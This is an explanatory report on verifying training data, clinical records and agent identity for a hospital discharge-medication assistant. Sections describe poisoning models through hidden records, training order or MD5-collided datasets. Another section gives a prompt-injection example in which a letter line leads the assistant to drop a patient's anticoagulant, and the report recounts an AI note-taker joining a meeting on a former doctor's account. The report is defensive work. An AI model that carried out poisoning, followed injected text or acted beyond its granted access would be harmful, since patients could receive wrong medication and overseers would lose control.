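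De-identification programs often hide dates by shifting them. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days preserves the order of events, but shifting each date separately may make a drug appear to stop before it started. Exclusions can matter just as much. If someone dropped every patient on more than ten drugs because the notes were too long, the model would not be trained on the kind of patient for whom Mistral-7B missed most of the drugs in Pator's test.

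In *AI Model Passport*, Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose also recording the data labellers' expertise, including years of experience, because it can affect the quality of the labels and of any model trained on them.

### Four formats for the record

Four formats make parts of the record machine-readable. Software can search and check those parts, which it could not do if a hospital wrote the whole record in a text document.

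PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes the history of data as a network of entities, activities and agents. For example, an original discharge record is an entity, de-identification is an activity that uses it, and the program that performs the de-identification is an agent. The de-identified record is a new entity, linked to the original. PROV can also mark an entity as invalidated, such as when a patient opts out.

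HealthDCAT-AP is a standard for describing health datasets in a catalogue, so that researchers elsewhere can find them and request access. It extends a general European catalogue standard and was still being finalised when Kalokyri and colleagues wrote. Croissant, from the AI industry group MLCommons, is a common format for dataset descriptions that machine-learning tools can exchange.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* takes a standard for tracing the origin of photos and videos and adapts it for datasets and models. The publisher signs a manifest that lists the address and hash of each file. Most datasets cannot hold a manifest inside the file, so the publisher stores it in a separate file alongside the data.

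| Format | Main use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | The steps from original record to training data | Whether the steps happened as described |
| HealthDCAT-AP | Finding a health dataset and its terms of access | The history of individual records |
| Croissant | Exchanging dataset descriptions between tools | How any model used the dataset |
| C2PA manifest | Detecting changes since someone signed | Whether the contents are true |

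The five hospitals would probably need more than one of these. They could describe the dataset in HealthDCAT-AP, record its history in PROV, and cover both records and the data files with one C2PA signature.

C2PA recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation portions of a dataset. Someone could raise a model's score by copying test cases into the training portion, without altering any case. According to the guidance, an attacker can also poison a model by changing the order in which it is trained on the data, so a thorough provenance record has to include that order.

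### How a hash tree commits to a million records

C2PA uses a flat list of hashes, which is simple and works well for a few files. If the five hospitals listed every discharge record separately, the hashes alone would take about 34 megabytes, and checking one record against the signature would require the whole list.

A hash tree avoids this. It is the same structure that Sigstore uses for its transparency log. With four records, the hospitals would compute:

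- h1, h2, h3, h4 = the hashes of the four records
- h12 = SHA-256(h1, h2) and h34 = SHA-256(h3, h4)
- root = SHA-256(h12, h34)

They sign and publish only the 32-byte root hash. This commits them to the dataset, because changing even one dose in one record would produce a different root hash.

To prove later that the third record was in the dataset, they give an auditor that record, h4 and h12. The auditor hashes the record, combines the hash with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12, and compares the result with the published root. The auditor never sees the other three records.

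Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof. The full dataset has 1,048,576 entries, or 2^20, so 20 hashes are enough. They take up 640 bytes.

Proving that a record is absent is harder. If a patient opts out before version 4, the hospitals may want to show that they removed the record, but they can't do this with an ordinary hash tree unless they reveal everything. They could instead sort the records by number before building the tree. To show that record 5,017 was removed, they would then show that records 5,016 and 5,018 are adjacent. The auditor would also need some assurance that the whole tree is in order, since a dishonest hospital could have put record 5,017 somewhere else.

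### Why a bare hash can reveal a patient

Publishing SHA-256 hashes of short patient records can reveal almost as much as publishing the records. Although nobody can reverse a hash directly, anyone can hash guessed inputs and compare the results. If a record holds only a date of birth, a sex and one diagnosis code, a century of birthdays, two sexes and about 70,000 codes give 36,500 × 2 × 70,000, or about 5.1 billion, possible records. A modern graphics card can hash all of them in seconds.

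Longer records are harder to guess, but anyone who already has an exact copy of a record could hash it and learn whether it is in the dataset. If an insurer did this with a dataset from an HIV clinic, a match would disclose the patient's diagnosis. Identical records also have identical hashes, so an outsider could spot the same record in two datasets that the hospitals meant to keep separate.

The usual remedy is to add a long random value, called a salt, to each record before hashing it:

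- leaf = SHA-256(salt, record)

A random 256-bit salt for each record makes guessing infeasible as long as the hospital keeps the salts secret. To prove that one record was included, the hospital reveals only that record's salt. The neighbouring record needs a different salt because its hash is one of the 20 that the auditor receives. If the hospital used one salt for the whole dataset, a single audit would expose every record to guessing.

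Separate salts also help when a patient asks for deletion. The hospital can destroy both the record and its salt, which makes the hash that remains in the old tree useless. But the hospital can then no longer prove what the record contained.

### The AI Model Passport

Kalokyri and colleagues combine several of these formats in the AI Model Passport, which records how a medical model came about. They built it for ProCAncer-I, an EU project with more than 9.5 million MRI images from over 14,300 prostate patient cases. For each model, the passport is meant to record:

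- who supplied the patient data, when, and how they anonymised it
- who processed or labelled the images, with which tools, and whether they worked by hand
- the dataset's catalogue description and a unique identifier
- the code, settings, software versions and test scores from training
- the model's purpose, risks, licence and owner

A program called AIPassport collects most of the technical entries from tools that developers already use to track code and experiments. Developers have to type in other entries themselves, such as the intended purpose and possible misuses.

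As a proof of concept, the team tracked one model that outlines suspected prostate tumours on MRI scans. The passport recorded the conversion of the scanner files, the preparation of the images, the training settings and the accuracy of the result. This shows the software can record a real project, but the paper does not report how much time the passport saved, whether an outsider could rebuild the model from it, or whether it would reveal tampering with the data.

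Tampering is a concern because the passport identifies files by MD5, an old type of hash. Researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 value. MD5 still catches accidental damage, but a dishonest insider could prepare a clean dataset and a poisoned one with matching hashes, submit the clean one for review and train on the other. SHA-256 would prevent this. Kalokyri and colleagues also don't describe a digital signature on the passport, and without one a reader can't be sure who wrote it.

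The passport also leaves out training runs that the developers rejected, to save storage. A reader therefore can't tell how many versions the developers trained before choosing one. If they trained hundreds, the chosen version's test score may be partly due to luck.

The current tool doesn't support federated learning or monitor models in use. Kalokyri and colleagues call it open source, but when they wrote, only project members could access the code. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, found the same pattern in 44 studies of responsible AI tools, including model passports and provenance records. Many studies presented prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions.

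### Did the model really learn from this dataset?

A C2PA manifest for the fine-tuned assistant would list the original model and the discharge records as "ingredients". The signature shows that the developer named these ingredients. If the developer had added 250 harmful records to the training run and left them off the list, every hash and signature would still verify.

To rule this out, somebody would have to show that:

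- new weights = Train(program, settings, starting weights, these records in this order)

One way to check is to repeat the training, but this is expensive and usually gives slightly different weights. C2PA suggests that developers record intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An auditor could then repeat a few short stretches of training between checkpoints and compare the results. The comparison would still have to allow for small differences, and a dishonest developer might hide changes within that allowance, as Liu and Tsai did with quantized files.

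Attested training uses the protected hardware described earlier for rented models. The training program computes the hash tree's root as it reads the records, and the hardware signs a statement that links the root to the program, the starting weights and the finished weights. Under C2PA, developers can add an attestation of the software and devices to a model's manifest. Attested training seems practical for fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on a single server. But training a large model from scratch may involve thousands of processors, and the attestation would have to cover all of them and the links between them. As with rented models, the hospital still has to trust the chip maker and whoever inspected the program.

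A cryptographic proof of training would remove the need to trust the hardware, but producing one takes a lot of computation. In 2024, a proof system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with ten million weights. The assistant's model has 800 times as many weights, so if the work grew in proportion, one step would take 200 hours and a modest fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps about 23 years. Newer systems may well be faster, but they would have to be roughly 8,000 times faster to finish that run in a day.

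Even a perfect proof would show only that the model was trained on the dataset. The proof would still be valid if the dataset contained thousands of wrong medication lists that a pharmacist had approved.

### Federated learning: training without pooling records

The five hospitals may not be allowed to combine their records, or may not want to. In federated learning, the records stay where they are and the model travels:

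1. A central server sends the current model to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends back an update, which says how much to change each weight.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the result and starts the next round.

If every hospital signs its updates, an outsider can't pose as one of them. But suppose four hospitals send a change of +1 for one weight and the fifth sends −9. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 9) / 5 = −1, so the fifth hospital alone has reversed the direction of the change. Its signature would be valid even if an attacker had broken into its server or its staff had mixed up milligrams and micrograms.

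The server can limit the damage by taking the median instead of the average. The median of these five changes is +1, so the extreme value has no effect. But the fifth hospital might be a geriatric hospital with sound records and very different patients. The median would then discard what the model could have learned from its records about patients on many drugs.

In *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026) describe FedSecure-Chain, a system that looks for suspicious updates, limits the influence of any that get through, and logs each update's hash on a blockchain, a shared record that participants can't easily alter. They tested it on breast cancer datasets with five kinds of poisoning attack and report that the first two defences together significantly reduced the damage.

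Their models were small and built for tabular data, so the result is weak evidence about language models. Logging should scale well because it stores only hashes. Inspection would be harder to scale, because each hospital's full update to the assistant's model could contain eight billion numbers in every round.

According to research reviewed by Alruwaili and Moulahi, most earlier blockchain systems in this field focus on authentication and logging and offer weaker protection against poisoning. Their review also includes conflicting findings about the size of the threat. In one study, a small share of malicious participants substantially reduced accuracy, while another found federated learning more robust in practice than researchers had assumed.

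Privacy protections make updates even harder to inspect. An update can reveal something about the records behind it, so some systems use encryption that lets the server see only the total of all updates, which prevents it from inspecting each one for anything suspicious. Researchers have developed ways to compare updates without decrypting them, but these require extra computation.

Hash trees could make the hospitals partly accountable for their training data. Each hospital would publish the root of its own salted tree before training began. If the joint model later behaved badly, an auditor could visit a hospital, open a random sample of the committed records and compare them with the patients' charts. The audit would show whether the committed data was sound, but only attested training at that hospital could show that its model update came from that data.

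### How often do developers disclose their training data?

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% declared a training dataset in their metadata, while 29.6% named the model they were based on.

The 7.1% is only a rough guide. Some developers describe their data in the text of a model card, which a count of metadata tags would miss. A tag may also give only a dataset's name, with no version or hash. Named datasets can lack basic information about permitted use. In a sample of 3,338 datasets, *Permissive-Washing* found no licence file for 96.5%, though some may state their terms elsewhere.

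Disclosure counts also depend on how researchers treat derived models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) grades whether developers name their datasets and whether the public can obtain them, but for a derived model it grades only the data added in the derivation. By that rule, the volunteer's quantized copy would count as "not disclosed" even if the original developer had published every training document, because quantization adds no training data.

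For medical devices, the best recent evidence comes from the public summaries that manufacturers submit to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025, excluded 586 in which it found no relevant evidence, and analysed the other 519 in detail. Only 43 of the 519 (8.3%) contained evidence of traceability, and the share of all the summaries would be closer to 4%. The paper's definition of traceability also includes version control and audit documents, so the share that traced the training data is probably lower still.

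Smaller studies show which parts of a dataset record are missing. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 healthcare AI products and found the location of the training data for five, the collection period for three and the labelling procedure for three. HMP Global Learning Network reports a study of 24 FDA-authorized devices for dementia in which researchers searched FDA summaries and journal articles but found no information about training or validation data for 12 of the devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 gave patients' race or ethnicity.

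A manufacturer may have given the FDA more information than the public summary contains, so a missing entry does not mean the manufacturer has no record. Salih and colleagues found no significant improvement in overall reporting between 2021 and 2025, so a hospital that wants the seven items in the table above will usually have to request them from the manufacturer, preferably before signing the contract.

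## How are patient records, images and guidelines authenticated while the system is in use?

A hospital authenticates most patient records, images and guidelines by trusting the systems that store them. Standards let authors sign each kind of item, but signing is usually optional, so the discharge-medication assistant can often rely only on the storing system's logins and histories.

Suppose the assistant is drafting a medication list for a 74-year-old woman who came in with a blood clot in her lung. Her doctors prescribed apixaban, which prevents clotting, at 10 mg twice a day for the first week and 5 mg twice a day after that. She goes home on day nine. For each input, the hospital needs to know who wrote it, whether it has changed and whether it belongs to this patient.

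| Input | Who wrote it | How it may have changed | How it may not apply to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban prescription | A ward doctor | The doctor lowered the dose on day eight | The doctor had another patient's chart open |
| CT scan and report | The scanner; a radiologist | Someone edited the file in the archive | A technician picked the wrong name at the scanner |
| Last year's clinic letter | An AI scribe; the doctor who approved it | Someone corrected it later | A clerk filed it in the wrong chart |
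| Guideline on clot treatment | A medical society | The society replaced it | The passage is about children |

### The history of a prescription

FHIR stores a record as many small units called resources, such as one prescription or one test result. A Provenance resource is a separate unit that describes how another one came about. As HL7's *Resource Provenance* explains, it follows the W3C model used for training data, in which an agent is any person, organisation or device with some responsibility for an activity. A doctor is therefore an agent too. This invented record describes the dose change on day eight:

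| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| target | Prescription 812, version 3 | What the activity created or changed |
| occurred | 14 September, 10:42 | When the doctor changed the dose |
| recorded | 14 September, 10:43 | When the system wrote this record |
| agent | Dr Lindqvist, author | Who took part, and how |
| entity | Prescription 812, version 2, as "revision" | What the activity started from |
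| signature | Dr Lindqvist's signature on version 3 | Optional evidence of who signed and what |

Version 2 has the 10 mg dose and version 3 the 5 mg dose. If the assistant worked from a stored copy of version 2, it would send the patient home on twice the current dose, even though everything recorded about version 2 would still be genuine. The assistant should request the current version from the server each time it drafts a list.

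The Provenance record links to the prescription, but the prescription doesn't link back, so the assistant has to search for the record. The link also makes the record awkward to create, because the server assigns the prescription's new version number only when it saves the prescription. HL7 advises programs to submit both together, so that the server saves both or neither. A program can instead send the Provenance record in a special header when it submits the prescription and let the server fill in the link. Servers may ignore that header, so a hospital that relies on it should check that its server stores the record.

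FHIR also has an audit event, which records some of the same facts as Provenance. The program that makes a change usually prepares the Provenance record, while the system that handles the request often creates the audit event as it happens. Audit events also cover reading, so when the assistant reads the apixaban prescription, the server logs an audit event but needs no Provenance record, because nothing in the chart has changed. When the assistant files its draft, the hospital should have both. The hospital would search the audit events to find out who looked at the chart, and the Provenance records to find out where the 5 mg dose came from.

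In the widely used fourth release of FHIR, Provenance has no patient field, though HL7 added one in the fifth. The assistant can still compare the patient named in each resource with the patient it was asked about. This check would catch a faulty search that returned someone else's prescription, but not a prescription that a doctor entered in the wrong chart, because that prescription would name the patient whose chart it was in.

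### Signing a record that the server keeps changing

Without the signature, readers can't verify who wrote the example record or whether it has been altered. Any program with permission to write to the chart could file a record that names Dr Lindqvist, and a database administrator could change both the dose and its history.

Signing a FHIR resource is harder than signing a model file because the server normally alters the resource when saving it, such as by adding a version number and a time. HL7 warns that these changes invalidate any signature made beforehand. To avoid this, a doctor's program can save a prescription, confirm that the saved version is as expected, and then sign it. Alternatively, the signature can exclude the parts the server may change.

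Leaving parts of a record out of its signature creates a risk, and so do links between resources. Suppose a signed prescription reads "one tablet twice a day" and refers to a separate entry for the tablet. If someone changes that entry from 5 mg to 2.5 mg, the patient's dose halves while the signature on the prescription stays valid. HL7 raises the problem of changing references and describes signing complete documents as the best-understood use of signatures. A signed discharge letter that contains all its entries would avoid this problem.

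Some systems sign clinical records. The *Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform* guide uses Provenance to carry a practitioner's signature, which the platform returns after the practitioner logs in through the oneID service. In the United States, HL7's *Da Vinci Clinical Data Exchange (CDex)*, a guide for sending clinical data to insurers and others, supports signatures where business agreements require them but does not require them itself. These signatures mainly help recipients in other organisations. Within one hospital, the assistant will more often depend on the record server having identified the doctor correctly.

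### Signed scans and altered scans

The assistant reads the radiologist's report, not the CT scan. But the scan is the reason for the apixaban, so a false scan could put a patient on a drug that can cause bleeding, or leave a clot untreated.

Scanners save images in DICOM, the standard format for medical imaging. A DICOM file contains the pixels and a header with fields such as the patient's name, the hospital number and the examination. DICOM has supported digital signatures since the early 2000s. To sign an image, the scanner hashes the pixels and a set of header fields, signs the hash, and stores the signature in the file with a certificate and a list of the fields it covers. A radiologist can add another signature when approving the image. Software that checks a signature should also read the list, because a valid signature on the pixels does not tie them to a patient unless it also covers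 the patient's identifier.

Hospitals seldom use DICOM digital signatures, which the standard leaves optional, though there seems to be no reliable count of how many do. The signatures also complicate routine work, because an archive that changes an image's pixels when compressing it will invalidate the scanner's signature.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker could add tumours to unsigned lung scans or remove them. Their program cut a small block out of a scan, filled it with a convincing tumour or healthy tissue using a generative adversarial network (a pair of models trained against each other to produce realistic images), and pasted it back. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and judged 94% of the scans with a removed tumour healthy. After the team told them about the attack,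 they still misjudged 60% of the scans with an added tumour and 87% of those with a removed tumour. The team also got a hospital's permission to connect a small computer to its network, where it could intercept scans.

The experiment involved only three radiologists and only lung cancer, and its imaging models are now old. Newer image generators give no reason to expect the attack has become harder.

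Detection has improved too. In *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (2024), Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues trained a detector on untampered CT and MRI scans. Given one altered and one unaltered scan, it rated the altered one as more suspicious about 90% of the time for added evidence and 96% for removed evidence. That is good for a laboratory test but hard to use on a ward, because real tampering must be very rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered scans and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a hospital with 100,000 scans a year, ten of them altered:

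- real alarms = 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alarms = 0.05 × 99,990 ≈ 5,000

Staff would have to investigate about 550 alarms for each altered scan. A signature made at the scanner would let the hospital detect later changes without guessing from the pixels, but it would not help if the attacker already controlled the scanner. The hospital has to check the signature before converting the image, since an image model usually receives the pixels without the header or signature.

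### Labels for text that an AI produced

The record may name the doctor as the author of last year's clinic letter even though an AI scribe wrote most of it. HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* sets out two levels of detail for marking data that AI helped produce.

At the basic level, every resource that an AI produced or altered, even in only one field, must carry a label in the metadata at the top of the resource. The label's code is AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". A program can add further labels inside the resource to mark the exact fields the AI produced or altered. In a laboratory report, for example, it could label the coded conclusion but not the measured values.

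The second level is an optional Provenance record. For the clinic letter, it would contain:

- **target:** the letter
- **agent:** the scribe, described as a device with its manufacturer, name and version
- **agent:** the doctor who checked the text
- **entity:** the model card, the instructions given to the scribe, and any records it read

The guide's description of a device includes an identifier and a version but no field specifically for a hash. If a hospital switches from one quantized copy of a model to another under the same name and version, the two will look identical in its records. The hospital could avoid this by using the hash of the model's signed manifest as an identifier.

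The label does not show how much the AI contributed or whether anyone checked its work. John Moehrke, who co-chairs HL7's security group, distinguishes in *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025) between data that an AI wrote, data that it recommended and a human approved, and data that it helped with. The guide's ballot draft included experimental codes for finer distinctions, but HL7 has since removed them. A reader therefore could not tell a letter the scribe invented from one in which it corrected a single word, unless someone also recorded the Provenance.

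HL7 also changed its position on which level to require. Its January 2026 ballot draft let developers use either mechanism. *Agents on FHIR* (Health Samurai, 2026), an account of an August meeting with people working on the guide, reports that they were still resolving ballot comments and that opinion was moving towards a compulsory label. The later working draft makes the label compulsory. That draft is named "STU 1", for a first standard for trial use, but HL7 marks it as not an authorised publication. It builds on a package dated late October 2026, so the guide was still unofficial at that point.

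It is already in use on a small scale. Malte Sussdorff, an engineer at the German company cognovis, told the August meeting that his implementation was running in two practices with about ten doctors. The system transcribes speech, replaces identifying details, and uses a language model to propose entries for the record. A doctor approves each entry before the system saves it with its Provenance. Sussdorff said the coding took about a day, which suggests that cost is not the main obstacle, though he had help from an AI agent. Nobody has reported an independent trial.

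### When one model reads another model's text

Suppose the woman told her clinic doctor last year that she had stopped taking bisoprolol, a heart drug. The scribe wrote that she "continues bisoprolol", and the doctor approved the letter without noticing the mistake. A program at her general practice then copied it into a summary, and another program used the summary to write the hospital's admission note. The discharge assistant now finds bisoprolol in three documents, each under a clinician's name.

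The agreement looks like strong evidence. If each document had a 5% chance of being wrong about the drug, and the errors were independent:

- chance that all three are wrong = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

But two of the documents repeat the first, so the chance that all three are wrong is still about 1 in 20. From the labels, the assistant could at least detect that an AI had a part in all three. To detect that they share one source, it needs the entity fields in their Provenance records, which link the admission note to the summary and the summary to the letter. It could then flag bisoprolol as unconfirmed and leave the pharmacist to ask the patient.

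Chains like this need a separate record for each step. Sussdorff's system saves the transcribed speech as a resource with its own history before the language model reads it. If the final entry is wrong, the practice can see whether the error began in the transcription or the extraction. At the August meeting, Moehrke acknowledged that the guide did not yet address chains of AI models and planned to add a note that they were out of scope.

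Three gaps could leave the assistant with unlabelled AI text. The most basic is that HL7 relies on the producing system to declare AI involvement, and the guide does not cover detecting it. Second, a paragraph that a doctor pastes in from a chatbot has no label unless some program adds one. Third, the guide does not yet support HL7's older formats, v2 and CDA, so a letter sent between hospitals in either format could lose its label.

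The label could still be lost inside the assistant. In Pator's tests, Mistral-7B did better when a program turned the FHIR data into plain English sentences. A program like that could easily drop the metadata, and the label with it, before the model reads the text. The hospital should test whether the label reaches the model and whether it changes the answer. Someone may also be able to delete the label on purpose without invalidating the doctor's signature, because one of FHIR's standard ways of preparing a resource for signature leaves out all the metadata.

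The label will probably become less useful as AI spreads. HL7 defines an AI algorithm as any computer-based logic that might affect confidence in the data downstream. If most notes eventually carry the label, it alone will hardly help the pharmacist decide which ones to check, and the optional Provenance record will matter more.

### Guidelines in a search index

When the hospital loads a guideline, a program splits it into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. For each request, the agent converts its question in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest vectors, so the assistant does not read the whole guideline.

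A signature on the original document does not cover passages extracted from it. HL7's *Canonical Resource Management Infrastructure Implementation Guide* describes how to sign guidelines and similar material in FHIR so that a hospital can prove it has the authentic version. Many guidelines, however, arrive as unsigned PDFs. The hospital can download such a file from the publishing society's website, have a pharmacist confirm it is the right edition, and sign it on arrival.

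The loading program can then hash every passage and put the hashes in a signed list, together with the document's version and status. Before the model sees a passage, the agent checks that:

- SHA-256(passage text) = the hash in the signed list
- the document's version = the version the hospital currently accepts
- the document's status = current

The status check deals with withdrawn guidance. In April 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine, a common heartburn drug, because it could contain a substance that probably causes cancer. If a hospital had deleted its old heartburn guideline that week but not rebuilt its search index, the passages recommending ranitidine would have stayed in the index, unaltered and from the right society. An overnight rebuild would have left them available for up to a day, whereas a check at each request takes effect as soon as someone changes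 the status.

For each publisher, the hospital needs a named person or an automatic feed to report withdrawn guidelines, because the publisher has no way of knowing which hospitals have copied them.

The hash of each passage can reveal changes to its text but leaves other parts of the search unprotected. An attacker who changed only a vector could make a passage appear for the wrong questions or never appear at all. Someone could also delete the passage that warns against a drug, and every remaining passage would still pass the check. To detect changed vectors, the hospital can recompute them from the signed text with the same program and compare the results with the stored vectors. To detect deletions, it can compare the number of passages in the index with the number on the list.

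Even an intact passage can mislead if the loading program split the document in the wrong place. A guideline might recommend a dose in one paragraph and halve it for patients with poor kidney function in the next. If the agent retrieves only the first paragraph for a patient with poor kidney function, the text will be authentic but the advice will be wrong. Only a test with realistic patients would reveal whether the program keeps recommendations and their exceptions together.

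### Genuine text that misleads the model

Records can also contain text that a model mistakes for an instruction. A language model receives the hospital's instructions and the patient's data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose another hospital's day-surgery letter includes the standard line "Do not list anticoagulants on the discharge form". The line made sense for that hospital's form, but the assistant might follow it and leave out the patient's apixaban. An attacker could deliberately plant a similar instruction in a message to the hospital's patient portal. Authentication would not catch either case, because the server would correctly identify the sender and a signature would confirm that nobody had changed the text.

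Provenance can limit the damage if the agent uses provenance information. The agent could treat letters and messages only as evidence, and require every drug on the draft to link to a prescription or a question for the pharmacist. It could also compare the finished draft with the active prescriptions and stop if the draft omits one. An ordinary program can make that comparison without a language model, so the misleading sentence would not affect it.

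If the woman has stopped taking a drug without telling anyone, the comparison won't show it, because the prescription is still genuine. The pharmacist will find out only by asking her.

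## How does an AI agent prove who it is and on whose behalf it acts?

On 23 September 2024, the AI note-taker Otter.ai joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital where liver specialists were discussing their patients. It was running on the account of a doctor who had left the hospital fifteen months earlier. It recorded their discussion of seven inpatients and emailed a summary, with access to the transcript, to the people on the invitation.

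*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from Ontario's privacy regulator, the Information and Privacy Commissioner, gives the hospital's account of how Otter.ai got the meeting link without anyone breaking in. The doctor had used his personal email address in the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device, and the tool found the link in his personal calendar. He had not attended the meetings since he left, as Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*.

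The meeting link was a bearer credential, so anyone who had it could use it. Nobody checked which program was joining, or whether the doctor it worked for still had a right to hear about the patients. The commissioner's office recommended that hosts admit each participant by hand from a virtual lobby, and that the hospital audit whether departing staff lose all their access, including calendar invitations. The hospital had also blocked such tools on its own network, but that probably would not have stopped a former employee's software from connecting from outside.

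A hospital that runs its own agent can check the agent's identity and whom it is acting for on every request. The agent proves its identity with a short-lived credential that the hospital issues to the running program. It proves whom it is acting for with a signed token that names the agent and the person separately.

### Three ways to let an agent into the record

Dr Lindqvist marks the 74-year-old patient on apixaban as ready to go home, and the discharge-medication assistant needs the patient's prescriptions. The hospital could let the assistant use the doctor's login, give all its AI agents one shared service account, or give the assistant its own identity and delegate some of the doctor's authority to it.

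| | Doctor's login | Shared service account | Own identity, delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the log | Dr Lindqvist | "AI service" | The discharge agent, for Dr Lindqvist |
| What the agent can reach | Everything she can, including placing orders | Usually every patient on every ward | One patient's record, for a few minutes |
| What happens when she leaves | The agent stops, or continues in her name if nobody closes the account | Nothing | The agent can no longer get tokens in her name |
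| What a thief gains | Her whole account | Access to everything the agents can see | Very little, and briefly |

Having the agent use the doctor's login is the quickest option to set up, but the worst for an investigation. If the agent cancels a prescription, the log will show that Dr Lindqvist cancelled it, and she can't prove otherwise. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes giving agents one's own credentials as a common pattern. It singles out health information sharing as an area where organisations need to know who did what.

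Separate identities for agents are still uncommon. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, cites figures in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys (fixed secret strings that a program sends with each request), and the rest let them inherit a person's credentials.

### Keys left in files

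Fixed keys tend to end up where other programs can read them. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit of nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. One machine had twelve API keys in a start-up file, including one for the service that ran the agent's model. On two machines, any program could read the file that stored the agent's credentials. Six of the nine machines had no finding above low severity.

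The company fixed the four most serious problems on the same day by removing the keys from the start-up files and restricting who could read the others. It also saved backups of the old start-up files, which would still contain the keys. Maiti does not mention replacing the keys, so any that had already been copied would presumably still have worked.

Maiti, a security executive who helped build the system, proposes keeping the keys in a separate program that adds them to the agent's outgoing requests, so the agent has no key to leak. The paper's abstract describes this arrangement as deployed, but a later section lists it as a migration target. The audit is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than that the proposed fix works.

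### An identity for the running program

SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, removes the need to give an agent a fixed secret in the first place. SPIRE is the software that usually implements it. For the discharge agent it would work as follows:

1. The hospital registers a name, such as spiffe://hospital.example/discharge-agent, with the conditions that a program must meet to use it. These could be the hash of the program's package and the system account that it runs under.
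2. The agent starts and requests an identity from a SPIRE helper program on the same machine.
3. The helper looks up the facts about the agent's process from the operating system. It doesn't rely on anything the agent claims about itself.
4. If the facts meet the conditions, SPIRE issues a certificate for the name, often valid for only an hour. The agent keeps the matching private key.
5. The agent and the record server show each other their certificates and open an encrypted connection.

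Another program on the same machine can't obtain the agent's certificate just by requesting it, because its process would fail the check. If the hospital runs ten copies of the agent at once, each copy gets its own certificate and key. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block runs this system in production together with OAuth, the standard described next.

If the server downloads the weights separately, as in Kliukovkin's example, the certificate does not cover them, so the program itself has to reject any model whose hash differs from the approved one.

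### A token for one patient

SPIFFE leaves permissions to other standards. OAuth lets a person give one program limited access to another without sharing a password. An authorization server, run here by the hospital, issues an access token, which the program presents with each request.

In an OAuth token exchange, the agent sends the authorization server the token from Dr Lindqvist's session and proof of its own identity. The server returns a new token that names the doctor and the agent in separate fields. SMART on FHIR, the usual way of applying OAuth to health records, defines the codes for what the agent may do. For example, patient/MedicationRequest.rs allows the agent to read (r) and search (s) one patient's prescriptions. Other letters stand for creating, updating and deleting.

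The token for this discharge might contain:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| issuer | login.hospital.example | The authorization server, which signs the token |
| subject | dr-lindqvist | The clinician on whose behalf the agent acts |
| actor | spiffe://hospital.example/discharge-agent | The agent making the request |
| patient | 4471 | The only patient whose record it may use |
| scope | patient/MedicationRequest.rs, patient/Observation.rs, patient/List.c | Read prescriptions and test results; create a list |
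| audience | fhir.hospital.example | The only server that should accept the token |
| expiry | 15 September, 11:20 | Fifteen minutes after issue |
| key | Hash of the agent's public key | The token works only with the matching private key |

Because of the last field, the agent has to prove with each request that it holds the private key, so somebody who finds the token in a log can't use it without the key. An ordinary bearer token, like the Ontario meeting link, lacks this protection.

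Before it issues the token, the authorization server should work out what the agent and the doctor have in common:

- allowed = what Dr Lindqvist may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ this patient's record

The token permits only what both Dr Lindqvist and the agent are allowed to do. Dr Lindqvist can prescribe, but the agent can't, so the token does not permit an order. The agent also can't open the chart of a patient she has no right to see, even though it works on every ward and she doesn't. Token exchange does not apply this limit automatically. Someone at the hospital has to write the rule, and a careless rule could copy all of the doctor's rights into the token.

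The basic SMART codes don't distinguish between types of list, so permission to create a draft medication list also covers an allergy list. The record server therefore needs an additional rule that accepts only draft medication lists from this agent and keeps them as drafts until a pharmacist approves them. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions. Because the actor field comes from token exchange and not from SMART, the hospital should check that its record server reads the field and logs it.

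### When no doctor is logged in

Suppose the hospital wants the assistant to prepare lists at 5 a.m. for every patient due to leave that day. No doctor has an open session, so there is no doctor's token to exchange.

One solution is to let the agent act in its own name, using SMART's permissions for programs that run without a user. The log would then correctly show that no doctor was involved. These permissions can cover every patient, so the hospital should limit them to the patients on that day's discharge list.

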